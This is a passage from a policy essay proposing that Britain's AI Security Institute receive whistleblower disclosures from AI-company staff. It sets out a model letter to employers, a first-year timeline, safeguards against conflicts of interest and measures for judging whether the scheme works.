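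This is a strong reason to provide advice, though perhaps not from the body itself. Beri and Baker suggest the office could tell people whether they have reasonable cause to report. In Britain, only an employment tribunal can decide whether a disclosure qualifies for protection, so a worker who relied on the body's opinion could still lose their claim. An independent adviser such as the charity Protect can discuss the weaknesses of a case more freely than the agency that may have to investigate it.

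### Eight steps, and the powers they need

Informing employers mostly requires no new legislation. A statutory regulator can act only within its functions, but a government department can ordinarily write to companies about existing law.

| Step | Possible without new powers | Would need new powers |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the companies that employ the staff | Search the company register and ask | Make a company say who employs its researchers |
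| Write to a named director | Send the letter and publish it | Require a reply |
| State which disclosures the law protects and which contract terms are void | Explain existing law | Give a ruling that binds a tribunal |
| Supply a model staff notice | Offer the text | Make companies send or display it |
| Explain how the body handles reports | Publish its procedures and deadlines | Demand documents or enter premises |
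| Ask for the company's policy | Ask, and publish who replied | Compel the company to hand it over |
| Publish common defects | Describe them and suggest better wording | Order companies to correct them |
| Follow up | Read the policies again and survey willing staff | Penalise companies that do nothing |

The body would first have to identify the legal employer, which may not be the company whose name is on the model. Researchers in one London office could have contracts with a British subsidiary, an American parent or a staffing agency. The body would also have to choose which companies to write to. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* treats coverage as one of the early choices that will shape California's regime for years. Coverage matters less for a British letter, because the 1998 Act protects workers at companies of any size. The body needs no computing threshold and can write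 to a ten-person firm that tests other companies' models.

A letter to a named director is harder to lose than one to a general compliance address, and publishing it lets staff see what their employer has been told. Public letters to AI companies have a recent British precedent. In September 2026 a House of Commons committee published letters inviting four of them to give evidence, according to *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). All four sent representatives the following month, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). However, an invitation from Parliament carries more weight than a letter from a new agency, and attending a hearing is easier than rewriting a contract.

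The staff notice should name an internal contact and the outside body, and say that workers can go to the outside body first. It should also cover points that company policies tend to miss. According to the government's guidance for prescribed persons, *Whistleblowing*, British law protects a disclosure to a legal adviser in the course of getting legal advice, so a worried engineer can safely start there. The notice should warn that much stricter conditions apply to disclosures to newspapers or on social media, and give the time limits for tribunal claims and interim relief.

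When the body asks for the policy, it should also ask for the standard confidentiality and exit terms, which a reader of the policy alone would not see. OpenAI's experience in 2024 showed how much damage exit terms can do.

The body should publish its findings on the policies separately from its annual report on disclosures, which must not identify employers. If one document covered both subjects, readers would try to work out which company's defect led to which disclosure.

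### A British body's first year

Suppose ministers name the AI Security Institute as a prescribed person for frontier AI from 1 April 2027. The institute is the quickest choice because it already exists and has the technical staff.

The order should expressly include in the body's remit both the security of model weights and models that a company uses only internally, because protection depends partly on that remit. It should also name the institute itself rather than the minister responsible for it. Government ministers are exempt from publishing an annual report, so the public might never learn how many disclosures the minister received.

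| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| February 2027 | Survey AI staff in Britain, before any publicity |
| March | Test the reporting form with dummy reports |
| 1 April | The order takes effect and the channel opens |
| 4 May | Send the letter to every known employer on the same day, and publish it |
| 15 June | Replies due |
| September | Publish common defects and send each company private comments |
| October | Offer staff briefings to half the companies, chosen at random |
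| January 2028 | Repeat the survey and read the policies again |
| February | Offer briefings to the other companies |
| 30 September 2028 | Deadline for the annual report on disclosures to 31 March |

The first survey has to come before the letter to provide a baseline for the second. If 400 people answer each time, awareness would have to rise by about seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and by more if colleagues at the same company tend to give the same answers.

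Staggering the briefings would provide a rough experiment. Staggering the letter would test the letter better, but it would leave half the workforce uninformed about their rights for months. With perhaps 16 employers, eight in each group, only a large effect of the briefings would be detectable. Staff in the second group may also hear about the briefings from friends. Still, the body has to schedule the briefings in some order, and choosing that order at random would take no extra effort.

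### The one-page letter

A letter from the chair of another Commons committee to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), offers a useful format. It sets out its questions, asks for a reply within two weeks and says that the chair intends to publish both the letter and the response. Six weeks would be fairer for a request that includes contracts. The institute's letter could read as follows:

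> Dear [name of director], since 1 April, workers in Great Britain have been able to report dangers from advanced AI models to us. We are sending this letter to every company we know of that employs people here to develop or test such models. No report about your company prompted it. The law already forbids you to dismiss or otherwise punish a worker for a protected disclosure, and many contractors and agency staff count as workers. A worker can make a protected disclosure to you, or to us without telling you first, and it can concern a danger to health and safety even if nobody has broken a law. A contract term, including one in an exit agreement, has no effect if it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, but you can still protect confidential information in other ways. We also recommend three steps that the law does not require: sending the attached notice to all staff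 now and once a year; acknowledging concerns within seven days and answering them before any release they relate to; and giving one independent director responsibility for checking how you treat people who report. Please send us your whistleblowing policy and your standard confidentiality and exit terms by 15 June. You do not have to reply. We will publish a list of the companies that do. We will not tell you whether any worker has contacted us.

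The statement that no report prompted the letter protects the first whistleblower. If only one company received such a letter, its managers would wonder who had complained. The institute has to send the letters before it begins acting on disclosures, because by the second year the statement might no longer be true.

The two lists separate legal duties from advice. Ordinary British employers have no legal duty to have a reporting channel, and if the institute wrote that every company "must" have one, a company lawyer who spotted the error would have a good excuse to ignore the rest. If the government goes ahead with the duties in its October consultation, the institute could move some of the recommendations to the first list.

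As with the AI Office, a request about one particular test could still reveal a whistleblower's identity, so the institute should ask several companies the same question.

### Would the institute offend companies it depends on?

The most serious objection to naming the institute, raised earlier, is that it depends on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that this way of working has come under threat. The government values the arrangement highly, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports*. An official who receives a damaging report about a company may well hesitate to act on it if the same company is due to share its next model soon.

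The letter is unlikely to cause much offence, because it describes law that already applies and every company gets the same text. The conflict would arise over individual disclosures. The institute could put a separate team in charge of them, with its own head and budget, and exclude anyone who negotiates access from deciding whether to act on a disclosure. Publishing response times would make it harder to delay awkward cases.

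Some evidence suggests that the institute will state unwelcome conclusions. On 29 November 2026 it warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that Burnham read the warning to a parliamentary committee the next day. But it is much easier to warn about the whole industry than to make a finding against one company.

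A separate team therefore only partly solves the problem. A legal right to test models would be better, because a company could no longer retaliate by withdrawing access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of that power among its ten gaps, and notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents either. Narayan has said the government would consider regulation if it became the right way to secure testing. If Parliament creates an AI regulator, the disclosure team should move there. An independent regulator may still handle disclosures badly, since the FCA does not rely on banks' goodwill and still has to review how it treated a whistleblower.

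### Can it judge the reports?

A body without technical staff might not know what to do with a disclosure about a dangerous model. This is a good argument against giving the job to a general employment agency, but a weaker one against the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

A British AI body might receive only a few dozen reports, so volume should not be the main difficulty. The American securities regulator received about 25,000 tips in 2024, and critics say it had only 30 to 50 people to sift them, which is at least 500 tips each. But each report to the British body could be hard to check, and a claim about biological weapons could take a specialist weeks. The institute would need to set aside testers' time for this work, or the next model launch will always take priority.

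Hiring from industry also means that a report could reach the reporter's former manager, since several of the institute's leaders have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The form should let people name anyone who must not see their report. Having officials step aside from a case may not always be enough. The Commons letter to Narayan, written after the chair of a public research agency took a role at Anthropic, asks whether some conflicts are too serious for that.

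Some reports will belong with other regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) found that many British regulators deal with some AI harms but that no single body coordinates them. The institute would need agreements with the privacy and online safety regulators before it opened, so that a worker who chose the wrong body did not have to start again. It should ask for the worker's consent before passing on anything that could identify them.

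### What a letter to London can do about California

US and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes them as beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A director in London may have no say over a release that executives in San Francisco have already approved.

That limits what the letter can achieve, but the letter still applies. The British employer must obey British employment law whoever owns it, and it can send a notice and correct a contract without help from California. The government's guidance says that a worker can also disclose to another person they think is responsible for the wrongdoing. A London engineer who warns the American parent about the parent's own release may therefore be protected, and the notice should say so and give a contact at the parent company.

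The institute should send a copy of the letter to the parent's board, though it cannot force the board to act. If a disclosure showed an imminent danger, its most useful step might be to pass the evidence, with consent, to a foreign authority with more power, such as the AI Office. Staff in California need a different notice, because a British one would mislead them about their rights.

### The risk of paper compliance

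A company can forward the notice and file a policy but still ignore its engineers. This is a fair concern given the experience of Australia and Japan, where many policies remained defective despite detailed guidance and many workers did not know about channels their employers had set up.

The letter can help staff who don't know whom to tell, or who believe that an exit agreement silences them. These obstacles are real and easy to remove. The letter does much less for staff who know whom to tell but expect to be ignored. It corrects the employee's estimates, but the true chance of a fix, p, changes only if managers behave differently, which they have more reason to do if the institute visibly acts on reports.

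The institute can also ask for evidence that takes more than paperwork to produce. For example, a company could send a dummy concern through its own channel, without warning the people who run it, and record how long they took to reply and whether they protected the sender's identity. This would take a few hours of work. A company could legally refuse, but its staff might then trust the channel less.

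In the same session on 30 November, Burnham set out four principles for AI. One is that developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. None of the four mentions staff, but when a company fails to report an incident, its employees may be the only people who know about it. A government that wants rapid reporting therefore has a reason to care whether the notice reaches employees.

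### Measures of success

The institute should choose its measures before it sends the letter, so that it can't pick the flattering ones afterwards.

| Measure | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can name an outside body they may report to | Anonymous survey | Volunteers may know more than their colleagues |
| Staff who expect their employer to act on a serious concern | The same survey | Other news about the company also affects the answer |
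| Time to a substantive response | Company records and the institute's own | Companies may count a polite acknowledgment |
| Standard exit terms that clearly permit protected disclosures | Documents from companies | Individual agreements may differ |
| Concerns answered before the release they relate to | Company records | There may be very few |

To measure awareness, the survey should ask people to name a body they could report to, because asking whether they "know their rights" encourages them to say yes. A response should count as substantive only if it tells the person what the company or institute found or decided, and why.

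A company's median response time has to include concerns it has not yet answered. Otherwise, the company could improve its figure by never replying to the difficult ones. Suppose a company receives five concerns, answers three of them after 10, 20 and 30 days, and has left the other two unanswered for four months. The median is 20 days for the answered concerns but 30 days for all five.

The annual report should include the number of disclosures, but that number is a poor measure of success. A total of four or five would be even harder to interpret than the rise in tribunal claims that the experts Hodge quotes disagreed about.

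The institute should also say in advance what result would lead it to ask Parliament for more power. For example, it could commit to doing so if, by January 2028, more than a quarter of the companies had refused to share their policy or had kept an exit term that the letter told them was void. Companies would then know that ignoring a voluntary request could lead to a compulsory one.
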